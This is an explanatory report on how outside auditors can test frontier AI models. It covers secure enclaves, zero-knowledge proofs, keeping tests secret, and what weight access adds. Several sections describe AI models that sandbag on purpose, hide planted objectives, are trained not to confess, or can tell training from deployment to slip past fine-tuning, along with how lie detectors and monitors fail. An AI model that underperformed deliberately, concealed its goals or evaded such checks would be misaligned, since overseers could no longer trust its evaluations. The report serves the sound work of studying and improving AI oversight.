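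A dishonest host could pass this test by recognising its own fake activations and replacing them with the real ones. The test is more useful against mistakes, which do happen. Lin checked interp-engine on more than 50 models against other tools and found several errors in those tools. (How well auditors can detect deliberate manipulation with different kinds of access comes later.)

### Enclaves and remote attestation

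Tlaie and Farrell would prefer auditors to work at the developer's premises but don't consider this feasible for now. Remote audits therefore need another way to stop each side from deceiving or spying on the other, and secure enclaves are the most practical candidate. An enclave is a protected part of a processor that encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what runs inside.

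The auditor also needs evidence of what is running in the enclave, which remote attestation provides. When the enclave starts, the chip calculates a hash, or short fingerprint, of the software in it and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program both sides agreed on.

That program can also calculate a hash of the model's weights and include it in the signed report. If the production servers produce the same kind of report, the auditor can compare the two hashes to confirm that customers are using the audited weights, without seeing the weights. The hashes won't match if the servers store the same model at different precisions, because changing a single digit changes the hash.

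An enclave can hide the auditor's tests from the developer as well as the weights from the auditor. The auditor encrypts the prompts and vectors so that only the attested program can decrypt them, and the program returns only the outputs that both sides approved.

These guarantees depend on the chip's manufacturer and on the hardware having no exploitable flaws. Researchers have broken several kinds of enclave, in some cases by tampering with the machine itself. The developer keeps the machine in its own building, so the enclave protects the auditor better against casual snooping than against a determined attack.

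Enclaves add computing time mainly because data moving between chips has to be encrypted. This adds little for a model that fits on one GPU, but a trillion-parameter model may need 16, as in the vLLM-Lens test, and they exchange data throughout every run. The organisational work may be a greater burden. To prove that the audited weights are the deployed ones, the developer has to run its production servers in enclaves too, and update the agreed hashes whenever its software changes.

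OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has tested enclaves for AI evaluation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, its 2024 proof of concept let each side keep its main secret, but it ran only a benchmark, and the auditor had to be told the model's architecture. The approach is still some way from supporting patching or steering on a frontier model.

Hiding the architecture would be even harder with interventions. NNsight starts by giving the user the name and size of every layer. A host could offer standard names instead, such as "the residual stream halfway through the model", but an auditor who reads an activation there could still find its size by counting the numbers in it. Developers that consider such details secret would have to rely on a confidentiality agreement or return only scores calculated from the activations.

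### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof offers some of the same assurances without trust in a chip. It lets someone prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the secret numbers that went into it. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, designed an audit around such proofs:

1. The developer publishes commitments to the training data and weights. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: it hides its contents, but the developer can't change them later.
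2. The developer proves that training on the committed data produced the committed weights.
3. An auditor asks for the result of some function F of the data or the model.
4. The developer calculates F in private and publishes the result, with a proof that it used the committed data and weights.

The researchers demonstrated audits for copyright and censorship, among others. In principle, F could also be an intervention, such as adding a given vector at layer 40 and reporting the change in a logit difference. The proof would show that the developer ran exactly that experiment on the committed weights and reported the true result. To show that customers use those weights, the developer would also have to supply proofs for answers from the public interface.

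The proofs hide the weights and data but not the architecture. They also don't hide the audit from the developer, who has to know F to compute it. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the available proposals of this kind assume the developer can see the whole audit.

Cost is the main obstacle for large models. To generate one token, Llama 3.1 405B performs roughly one multiplication per weight. A steering experiment with 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each therefore takes about

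405 × 10⁹ × 10⁶ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁷ multiplications

before any controls. The proof has to account for all of them, and proving a multiplication takes far more work than doing it.

An auditor could reduce the cost by asking for proofs of only some runs. The developer would deliver all the results and commit to them, and the auditor would then choose k runs at random for proof. If the developer had falsified a share f of the results, the chance of catching at least one would be about

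1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If the developer falsified 5% of results, requiring proofs for 60 randomly chosen ones would give the auditor about a 95% chance of catching at least one falsified result. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, even 60 proofs of long answers would be a lot of work, so the method suits short runs, such as a patch that affects a single token. It is also less likely to catch a developer that changes only one decisive result.

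### Hiding the tests

Auditors have good reasons to keep their tests secret from the developer. Test questions that end up in training data no longer measure what a model can do in new situations, and a developer that knows how the auditor will score a model can raise the score without improving the model. Questions about cyberattacks or weapons can also be dangerous in themselves.

Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. The company's software detected the official test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and changed how the emission controls worked. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when an audit is taking place and runs the model itself.

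Developers can learn more about an auditor's thinking from causal interventions than from ordinary tests. A pair of matched prompts shows which cue the auditor suspects, and a steering vector shows which representation. If the next model were trained on this material, it might learn to treat those particular prompts as ordinary use. The auditor would then see a drop in evaluation awareness that didn't extend to other tests.

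Auditors currently have to trust the developer's word, in most cases, that it doesn't record their requests. Some developers offer customers a service without data retention, but Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether auditors get this or could verify it. They also knew of no cryptographic method for proving that a host keeps no logs. The makers of the ARC-AGI benchmark worried about leaks, so they tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set off the company's servers.

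Developers have a legitimate interest in seeing what runs on their machines. An earlier proposal for remote audits, by Andrew Trask and colleagues, requires the developer to read and approve all of the auditor's code. The developer needs to know that the program stays within the agreed limits, but doesn't need to see the prompts. NNsight's original design would help because its graph sets out the operations explicitly. The developer could inspect a template that adds a vector at layer 40 and returns one logit difference, while the prompts and the vector stayed encrypted until they reached the enclave. The program in the enclave would still need to enforce the limit on outputs, because a vector such as eⱼ can be part of an attempt to copy the weights.

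A neutral intermediary could do the same job without special hardware. It would run the model, check the auditor's program and show each side only what it was entitled to see. Bau suggests that NDIF could play this role at first, as a host with no commercial stake in the result. But the developer would have to hand over its weights, and the intermediary would become an attractive target for thieves. A developer worried about espionage may prefer an enclave in its own data centre.

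Telling the developer more could also help the audit. After METR, then called ARC, audited one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers can provide much of this help by giving auditors better access and more information about the model. They accept that auditors might still spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows, but think independence is worth that time.

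The developer's advice on which layers, vectors and steering strengths to use in interventions could save an auditor weeks. The auditor can get that advice using practice prompts and keep the final tests secret. Before running the final tests, the auditor can publish a hash of the prompts, settings and scoring rules, then reveal the originals once the results are in. Outsiders could check that the auditor didn't change the rules after seeing the results. Once the prompts are public, they are of little use for testing the next model, so the auditor will need to write new ones or show the originals only to another auditor instead of releasing them.

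Auditors working under voluntary agreements are in a weak position to demand any of this, because a developer that dislikes their terms can refuse the audit. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly drafted legal requirement could instead give auditors access that leaves the model insecure.

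## What access to the weights adds

People use "weight access" for three different arrangements. The auditor may use an interface to compute with weights that stay on the developer's servers, work on the developer's machines at the developer's premises, or hold a copy of the weights and run it elsewhere.

An interface such as NNsight can support training as well as patching, but only in the ways its designers allowed for. An auditor at the developer's premises can write ordinary code and use the developer's own training software. That can save a lot of time because, according to Casper and colleagues, fine-tuning depends on settings that often take weeks or months of testing to get right. But working on site doesn't guarantee access to the model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes how three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices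 investigating a security breach by the company's agents, but could not query the main model involved.

An auditor with a copy of the weights can run interventions without using the developer's machines, but has to supply the hardware and engineers and keep the weights from being stolen.

| Task | Interface | Developer's premises | Auditor's own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on the auditor's examples | yes, if the host accepts the data | yes | yes |
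| Fine-tune with the auditor's own loss | only if the host runs custom training code | yes | yes |
| Compare two checkpoints | if the host serves both | if the developer provides both | if the auditor receives both |
| Train a dictionary of features | only next to the model, on the host's hardware | yes, on the developer's hardware | yes, on the auditor's hardware |
| Repeat the work after the model's retirement | only if the developer keeps it running | only if the developer keeps it | yes |

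Some audits don't require access to the weights. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), a language model with a calculator completed a routine audit of small clinical prediction networks by querying them, without the model files. Large language models accept far more possible inputs, so queries leave much more of their behaviour unexplored.

### Fine-tuning to reveal hidden abilities

A model may fail a test because it lacks an ability or because something suppresses the ability. To find out which, an auditor can train the model briefly and see how quickly its score rises. Training lowers an error score called the loss. For N questions qᵢ with correct answers aᵢ, the simplest loss is

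L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | qᵢ)

Commercial fine-tuning services typically use a loss like this one. An auditor might prefer to add a second term:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | qᵢ) + βD

D measures how far the model's token probabilities on unrelated prompts have moved from the original's, and β sets the weight given to D. If the score rises sharply while D stays small, the model more likely had the ability already. Auditors need more than permission to upload examples to choose the loss, and Charnock and colleagues class that choice as white-box access.

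Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared changing the model with changing its input. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct and applied eight published "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to remove hazardous biology knowledge. With snapshots from each training run and one model from another team, this gave them 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five methods that change the input and six that change activations or weights. These are the scores on a multiple-choice test, where guessing gives about 0.25, for the best snapshot from six of the methods:

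| Unlearning method | After unlearning | Best change to the input | Best change to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Erasure of language memory | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Representation noising | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Random misdirection | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

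An auditor who had tried only input attacks would have concluded that representation rerouting worked, because the best of the five raised the score by just two points. Changing the model raised it by 40 points. The only method that held up, tamper attack resistance, also ruined the model's ability to hold a conversation.

Two of the five input methods used gradients to search for a prompt, so an auditor who had access to gradients but changed only the input could still have missed the knowledge.

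Fine-tuning probably revealed biology the models already knew rather than teaching them much of it, because they had very little training in which to learn so much from scratch. All of the fine-tuning took 16 steps or fewer, and a single step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best input method on 64 of the 65 models, and matched or beat a private input method from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. Fine-tuning therefore usually extracts at least as much as a clever prompt could, but it doesn't give a guaranteed upper limit. The 65 results are also far from independent, because the models all descend from one 8-billion-parameter model and most are snapshots of the same few training runs.

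### What fine-tuning costs

Short fine-tuning runs need little computation, but the model has to fit in memory. A common set-up takes about 16 bytes per weight, for the weight itself, its gradient and the running averages that guide training. For a model with 70 billion weights that comes to

70 × 10⁹ × 16 bytes ≈ 1.1 terabytes

or 14 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Training only a small adapter leaves the original weights fixed at about 2 bytes each, so two such GPUs can hold them, with more for working memory. For a trillion-parameter model the corresponding figures are 200 GPUs and 25.

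Finding out how capable a model could become takes longer training. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible before the company released its weights. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of supplying them, and assumed an attacker could spend millions of dollars on GPU time. On one biology test, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version scored higher than human experts. The trained version still did far worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

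Wallace and colleagues had OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software and some datasets that few outsiders could assemble. An auditor with a copy of a closed model would have neither, so for this kind of test, working on the developer's premises may well be more useful than having a copy.

### Models that underperform on purpose

Developers carry out unlearning, but a model might itself hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that the UK AI Security Institute and its partners staged to see whether auditors could detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which had learned to underperform unless the input contained a hidden trigger. The other three did not sandbag, though two of them had odd behaviors meant to mislead the auditors.

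The auditing team spent 160 person-hours on the five models, using prompts, transcripts and probes but no training or gradients. It classified one model correctly. It wrote that "Cedar" was the only model fit for deployment, but Cedar was sandbagging on most of the tests by imitating a smaller model.

The team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer from a test raised its scores sharply, and the team raised its estimated probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team also became less suspicious of one honest model. But it was now wrong about "Oak", which underperformed only on hacking challenges. The team trained Oak on other tasks, saw no improvement on the challenges and lowered its estimate from 93% to 49%. It ran out of time to train Oak on an example from the challenges. When the researchers did so after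 the contest, Oak's score rose by about 35 points. The team's final tally was two out of five.

A rising score did not prove sandbagging either. One honest model gained 10 points on science questions, and so did an honest reference model on a set of reasoning tasks. The size of the gain could mislead too: the hidden trigger raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so most of the 35 points came from something other than removing the sandbagging. An auditor can make a rough correction by giving an honest model the same training:

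hidden ability ≈ gain of the audited model − gain of the honest model

The correction is only rough because honest models in the contest also differed in how much they gained.

Taylor and colleagues recommend using this kind of training to remove sandbagging instead of detecting it. That is good advice for an auditor measuring what a model can do, who needs the higher score but not the reason for it. An auditor who wants to know whether the model was hiding something needs more evidence.

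The contest had only one auditing team, and the models in it had learned to underperform from examples. A model that decides on its own to underperform could be harder to unlock. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* reports that combining training on examples with reinforcement learning can restore a model's full performance, even when the trainers are weaker than the model. But evaluation awareness is a problem for fine-tuning too. The method fails if the model can tell training from deployment, because it can then do well during training and underperform again afterwards.

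### Changing the model without training it

Adding random noise to the weights is a less demanding test. The idea is that noise disrupts sandbagging more than it damages the underlying ability. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) called the resulting rise in scores a reliable signal of sandbagging, but Taylor and colleagues could not confirm this for Cedar and Oak. The best score with noise averaged 1.09 times the original score where the models sandbagged and 1.04 times where they did not, with a wide spread in both cases.

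Changing activations worked much better in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* by Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026). They studied eleven models that needed a password to answer multiple-choice questions properly. For a unit vector v that separates honest from sandbagging runs, they replaced an activation h with

h' = h − (h · v)v + t\*v

where t\* is the average value of h · v in honest runs. This restored 94% to 101% of the lost performance, about as much as fine-tuning, without changing a weight.

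One of their models shows why simply removing the component along v can fail. In that model h · v was about −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. Performance jumped about 61% of the way between the two. Setting the component to zero goes only

28 / (28 + 68) ≈ 29%

of the way, and it recovered only 26% of the lost performance. An auditor who tried that alone could have decided that the direction hardly mattered.

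To calculate t\*, the auditor needs a few examples of the model performing honestly, which are hard to get if nobody knows the password. The vectors also depended on what caused the sandbagging, so a vector from a model fine-tuned to sandbag did not unlock one prompted to do so.

*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes similar edits and says that applying them requires weight access. That is true for someone running an open model at home, but an interface for reading and writing activations would be enough for a closed model.

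### Comparing two checkpoints

An auditor with two versions of a model can look for what changed between them. Subtracting one set of weights from the other takes minutes on ordinary hardware and shows which layers changed most:

Δ = W_later − W_earlier

Comparing a model with its original would have immediately settled one case in the sandbagging contest. The model "Yew" was a copy of the honest reference model with extra layers that did nothing, but after 240 hours the auditors were 95% confident that it was sandbagging. They had the weights of both models, but the rules forbade them to work out which original each contest model came from, because the comparison would have made the contest too easy. Auditors of commercial models should ask to make this comparison.

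However, a large Δ does not show what the change does, and even harmless fine-tuning can alter most weights slightly. The auditor can next run both versions on the same prompts and compare their activations, which takes about twice as much compute as running one model. To test whether a difference causes a behaviour, the auditor has to move activations or weights from one version to the other and check whether the behaviour transfers too.

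Sparse autoencoders can make the differences between two versions of a model easier to read, if the same features exist in both. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the base versions of Google's Gemma 3 models, then trained them a little further on the chat versions. Researchers can compare the two versions directly because the autoencoders start from the same dictionary of features.

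Even then, the comparison can be ambiguous. After the contest, Taylor and colleagues found a feature for possibly incorrect information that seemed more active during tests in Cedar than in the model Cedar came from. But the difference appeared only when they measured activity relative to each model's level in ordinary chat, where the feature was unusually inactive in Cedar. The feature's strength also correlated only weakly with the amount of sandbagging.

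### Training dictionaries and searching for circuits

The auditors in the contest had not tried sparse autoencoders because training them for each model would have taken too long. The later analysis used one that the company Goodfire had already published for Llama-3.3-70B.

Moving the data is the first obstacle. The residual stream activations for one token in that model take up about 1.3 megabytes, so a billion tokens take up 1.3 petabytes. Downloading them at 10 gigabits per second would take 12 days and would exceed any sensible limit on outgoing data, so the training has to happen where the model is hosted.

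Training interpretability tools such as sparse autoencoders also takes a lot of computing. For its first Gemma Scope release, Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B took, and stored 20 pebibytes of activations. For Gemma Scope 2, which covers five models of up to 27 billion parameters, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes and trained over a trillion parameters, more than 20 times as many as the five models have together.

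Those figures are for complete sets covering every layer, with several sizes of dictionary. An auditor with one question may need only one dictionary at one layer, which costs a small fraction of this. But some features are spread over several layers, and tools that follow them are far more expensive. If each feature can write to its own layer and every later one, a model with 80 layers needs

80 × 81 / 2 = 3,240

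sets of output weights instead of 80. McDougall and colleagues had to split these weights across many devices and write specialised code to keep the computation manageable. They trained tools spanning all layers only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

Searching for a circuit can be much cheaper. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, or 5,120 heads. Patching every head on 100 pairs of prompts takes 512,000 runs, or 16,000 batches of 32. At the 2.4 seconds per batch that NDIF needed for this model, the search takes

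16,000 × 2.4 seconds ≈ 11 hours

Testing every pair of heads to catch backup heads would take about three years at the same speed, so auditors first use gradients to narrow the search. Both steps can run on the host's servers.

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* replaces parts of the model with a more readable substitute, called a "replacement model", and traces a prompt through it. This again requires compute for training, because the substitute has to learn to imitate the original across all layers. The imitation is only approximate, so the auditor still has to check any circuit found this way by intervening on the original model.

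A developer that has already trained such tools could save auditors most of this expense by sharing them. The auditors could then train a smaller dictionary of their own as a check.

### What only a lasting copy provides

In 2025, a team led by Felix Hofstätter reported that steering did not restore the abilities of password-locked models, and published the models' weights. Because they had those weights, Le and colleagues could re-examine the finding by testing their own method on the same models. It restored 99% and 94% of the lost performance on multiple-choice questions in two models, and 44% in a third. The earlier team had added a vector, while Le and colleagues set the component along a vector to a particular value. If Le and colleagues had used different models, they could not have ruled out that the change of models explained the different results.

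A copy of the weights lets another auditor repeat an experiment years later, even if the developer has retired the model. The auditor can also try a control that nobody had thought of at the time, or check whether a disputed result came from an error in the code. Charnock and colleagues say that independent replication requires continued access to the same model after newer versions replace it. An interface provides that access only as long as the developer pays to run the model.

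A copy also frees the auditor from the developer's queue, software updates and list of permitted operations, and the developer does not see the tests. But a copy of the weights leaves out the system prompt, filters and tools that customers encounter, and tests on it do not cover later versions. A developer unwilling to hand over a copy could instead agree to keep audited versions available for a fixed number of years, or deposit them with a third party that would run replications. Either would help if the model is retired, but the auditor would still depend on someone else's servers.

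### Open models as stand-ins

For now, researchers do most of this work on models whose weights anyone can download. Some results carry over to closed models. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients to build prompts on open models, then trying those prompts on the closed ones. Their success on the closed models is direct evidence that open and closed models share weaknesses.

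Measurements of ability carry over less well from open models to closed ones. *TamperBench* (2026) puts open models only several months behind, but that gap can matter a great deal for a dangerous ability. Even after OpenAI's worst-case training, gpt-oss-120b did worse overall than o3, a closed model OpenAI had released months earlier. An auditor who had used gpt-oss-120b to estimate o3's abilities would have underestimated them.

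Findings about mechanisms are even harder to transfer. If vectors for sandbagging differ between training methods within the same family of models, there is little reason to expect a vector from Llama to work in Claude, whose training is secret. Both sandbagging models in the final contest came from Llama-3.3-70B, so even the success of one-example training needs to be replicated in other models. Some closed models reason at length before answering, and Taylor and colleagues warn that training them on another model's answers could disrupt their style of reasoning.

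Open models are most useful for testing audit methods. Researchers can plant a behaviour in a model, try to detect it with different kinds of access, and count the mistakes. Goyal and colleagues did this for lie detection with four open models. An auditor can also debug an experiment on an open model before running it on a closed one. Casper and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in which the developer gives the auditor a mock model to practise on, then runs the finished code on the real model.

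## How audit results change with access

Contests and experiments with planted behaviours have produced conflicting results on how much seeing a model's internals helps auditors, partly because the auditors had different tasks.

### One hidden objective, four teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, which score answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only send the model text.

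The contest's results favour deeper access, but they don't show how much access to the weights helped. The model was trained partly on documents about the planted behaviour, so a team could have searched the training data for it without running the model. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, treats training data, conversation with the model and access to its internals as three separate routes for an audit, and the winning teams had all three. The sample is also tiny. If access had made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with only text.

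A later experiment comes closer to testing access to the weights alone. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, made hundreds of variants of Llama-3.3-70B, each with a planted behaviour, and trained a single adapter that gets a variant to describe its behaviour. They then attached the adapter to an open copy of Marks and colleagues' model, without using that model's training data. Across 100 general questions, the copy's answers disclosed 16 of its 52 planted behaviours, compared with 2 without the adapter. None of the answers stated the objective the behaviours had in common.

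An auditor who can train a model may learn a lot about it without its training data, but still miss the explanation. Introspection adapters also require the suspect model's base model, and they don't always work. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested them on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and found that the share of correct reports ranged from 0% to 100%.

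### A grid of access, data and compute

Goyal and colleagues varied three resources separately, whereas a contest between teams changes several things at once. They replaced the human auditor with a detector, a small neural network trained to carry out the audit. Access is what the detector receives: first the model's output, then its logits or log probabilities, then its hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. Data is the number of queries or transcripts. Compute is the number of parameters in the detector, which is narrower than the usual meaning and excludes, for example, the computation needed to fine-tune the model.

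| Task | What the auditor has to find out | Models audited | Data | Detector parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | How far the average predictions for two groups differ | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Manipulation | Whether the developer returned the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 |
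| Lie detection | Whether a reply is a lie | 4 open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | about 1,200 to 30,000 |

They ran every combination 64 times with different random choices. For fairness they measured the average error of the estimate. For the other two tasks they used AUROC, which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply:

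AUROC = P(s_lie > s_honest) + ½ P(s_lie = s_honest)

Suppose three lies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two honest replies score 0.5 and 0.2. That makes six pairs of a lie and an honest reply. The lie scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

AUROC doesn't depend on how common lies are, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but can make them look better than they are. For example, if 1% of 10,000 replies are lies, a detector that catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies will flag 90 lies and 495 honest replies. Only about 15% of the replies it flags are lies.

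### Fairness and sampling error

Access helped least in the fairness task, where giving the detector access to more of the model reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger detector reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the detector had at least 10,000 parameters.

This is what one would expect, since the fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. If the auditor sends n/2 queries for each group and about half of each group gets a positive prediction, the standard error of the simplest estimate is

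SE = √(0.25 / (n/2) + 0.25 / (n/2)) = 1/√n

The standard error is 0.10 with 100 queries and 0.05 with 400. The auditor can get the answer from the outputs and mainly needs enough of them.

Access and data aren't wholly separate, although the experiment treated them as independent resources. An auditor with a copy of the weights can run as many queries as the hardware allows, while an auditor using an interface may face a query limit.

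### Catching a swapped response

In the manipulation task, the developer received one input but returned the model's response to another. To make the swap hard to detect, Goyal and colleagues chose the nearest input for which the model gave the opposite answer with similar confidence. They tested the detector on models that were not used in its training.

With only the yes-or-no output, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the detector. A "yes" is a plausible answer to almost any input if the auditor doesn't know the model. Averaged over query counts and detector sizes, access to the logit raised the AUROC by 0.08, and the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer added another 0.05. With full read access, the AUROC was therefore about 0.69, which made detection possible but not reliable.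 Using more than about 100 queries per model improved the results only slightly.

The result is directly relevant to remote audits, in which the host could run something other than what the auditor asked for. Early layers are useful there because they still carry details of the input that later layers have dropped. But the simulated developer cheated only by passing on real activations from the wrong input. A more determined developer could invent activations to match the auditor's input. Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder than changing an output, which seems right, but they did not test it. The classifiers also had only five input numbers and 57 neurons, so the gains may not be the same size in language models.

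An auditor with a copy of the weights could easily catch this fraud by running the same input and comparing the answers.

### Lies the detector has practised on

The lie-detection task used *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2026), a collection of lies and honest replies from open models. For training, Goyal and colleagues chose conversations in which a user asks whether a simple statement is true. A hidden system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the prompt told the model to deceive and the model gave a wrong answer about something it otherwise gets right.

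Giving the detector one hidden layer, the one nearest the output, raised its AUROC by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the detector 25 times larger raised the AUROC by at most 0.035. With that one hidden layer, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.92 using 100 transcripts, compared with 0.90 using 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers.

The comparison suggests that data cannot replace access, but the average depends heavily on one model:

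| Model | 3,000 transcripts, text and log probabilities | 100 transcripts, plus one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, plus one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama 70B | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.904 | 0.924 | 0.981 |

More data did better than access to the hidden layer for Mistral and matched it for Gemma. Without Qwen, the averages are 0.910 for more data and 0.905 for hidden-layer access. But access to the hidden layer helped for all four models when the amount of data stayed the same.

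The gains from access may also look larger than they would in a real audit, because the text-only detector was weak. It received the frequencies of the words in a reply, compressed to 128 numbers. One of Llama's lies was that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, is a traditional dish. Any capable language model would recognise that as false from the text alone. Goyal and colleagues describe their scores as lower bounds, since a better method might do more with the same resources.

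The gains from deeper layers were small because there was almost no room left for improvement. In a side experiment, the researchers gave logistic regression, a much simpler method, the uncompressed activations from the first available layer, and it scored at least 0.994 for every model. Deeper layers might have contributed more on a harder test.

"Data" also has an unusual meaning in this task: transcripts labeled by whether the reply was a lie. An auditor of a commercial model can buy more queries, but the labels are harder to get because they require knowing what the model believes.

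### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

An auditor rarely knows in advance how a model will lie. Goyal and colleagues therefore tested detectors they had trained on instructed lies on three other kinds from *Liars' Bench*. In the first, the model falsely denies knowing an answer because the user has stated a harmful purpose. In the second, it picks a wrong multiple-choice answer for the same reason. In the third, it gives a false description of its own character. With the most data and full read access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones.

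These are the scores after training on 3,000 transcripts, averaged over detector sizes:

| New kind of lie | Model | Reply text only | All levels of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies knowing | Llama | 0.539 | 0.559 |
| Denies knowing | Mistral | 0.405 | 0.678 |
| Denies knowing | Qwen | 0.628 | 0.870 |
| Picks a wrong option | Llama | 0.411 | 0.492 |
| Picks a wrong option | Mistral | 0.455 | 0.471 |
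| Picks a wrong option | Qwen | 0.530 | 0.743 |
| Describes itself falsely | Llama | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| Describes itself falsely | Gemma | 0.654 | 0.793 |

Detectors with full access did better than those with text alone in all eight cases, although Llama's and Mistral's were still no better than guessing on multiple-choice lies. On those lies, all three models' detectors did better with log probabilities and no deep layers than with full access. Llama's scored 0.570 without the deep layers and 0.492 with full access. According to the paper's discussion, hidden states don't seem to help with unfamiliar lies, which fits the results for multiple-choice lies but is too broad for the others.

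Once the detectors had hidden layers, more training data made them slightly worse on new lies, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average. They probably learned features peculiar to the training set. The activations came from runs that included the system prompt, so a detector could score well by recognising an instruction to deceive, which is absent when a model lies for some other reason. Like other probes, these detectors may respond to something that does not produce the lie.

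Kretschmar and colleagues found that existing lie detectors systematically fail on some kinds of lie, especially those that the transcript alone doesn't reveal. In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2026) compared white-box and black-box deception detectors directly and found that the white-box probes did only slightly better.

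### Auditing agents with internal tools

A lie detector can only test a question that someone has already chosen, but an auditor often has to find out what is wrong with a model first. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this task with AI agents in place of human teams. They planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or secretly favouring Russia's interests, in each of 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, and trained the models not to confess. The auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, made 16 attempts at each model with each tool. In each attempt, it could chat with the model and use that one additional tool. It then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right.

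Three of the tools use only text but require an unusual interface. Prefilling lets the auditor write the beginning of the model's answer. User persona sampling, which comes from Marks and colleagues' contest, has the model write the user's next message. Text completion drops the chat format and has the model continue a plain text. Each tool also had a version in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts. The table also includes two results from Shenoy and colleagues, who ran the same test.

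| Tool, in addition to chat | What it requires | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | text | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling with a helper model | text in the user's turn | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | text in the model's turn | 51.6% |
| Best tool using internals | reading or changing activations | 44% |
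| Steering towards honesty | changing activations | 22.3% |
| Introspection adapter | training | 59% |

Text-based tools did better than every tool that worked on activations. Shenoy and colleagues present their adapter as the new best method, six points ahead of the next best, which scored 53%. But Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for text completion, which would reduce the lead to one point.

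The text tools' gains came from the helper model. Without it, the three tools scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than ordinary chat. The successful versions tried more prompts, and more varied ones, which supports the view that an auditor can learn a lot from extra queries without deeper access.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Some models had learned it from 40,000 invented documents describing it, and others from conversations demonstrating it. Text completion revealed the behaviour in more than 80% of attempts on the models trained on documents, probably because they had learned from plain text and reproduced it. The gains were modest on the models trained on conversations. Where the researchers had also used their stronger method of training models not to confess, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

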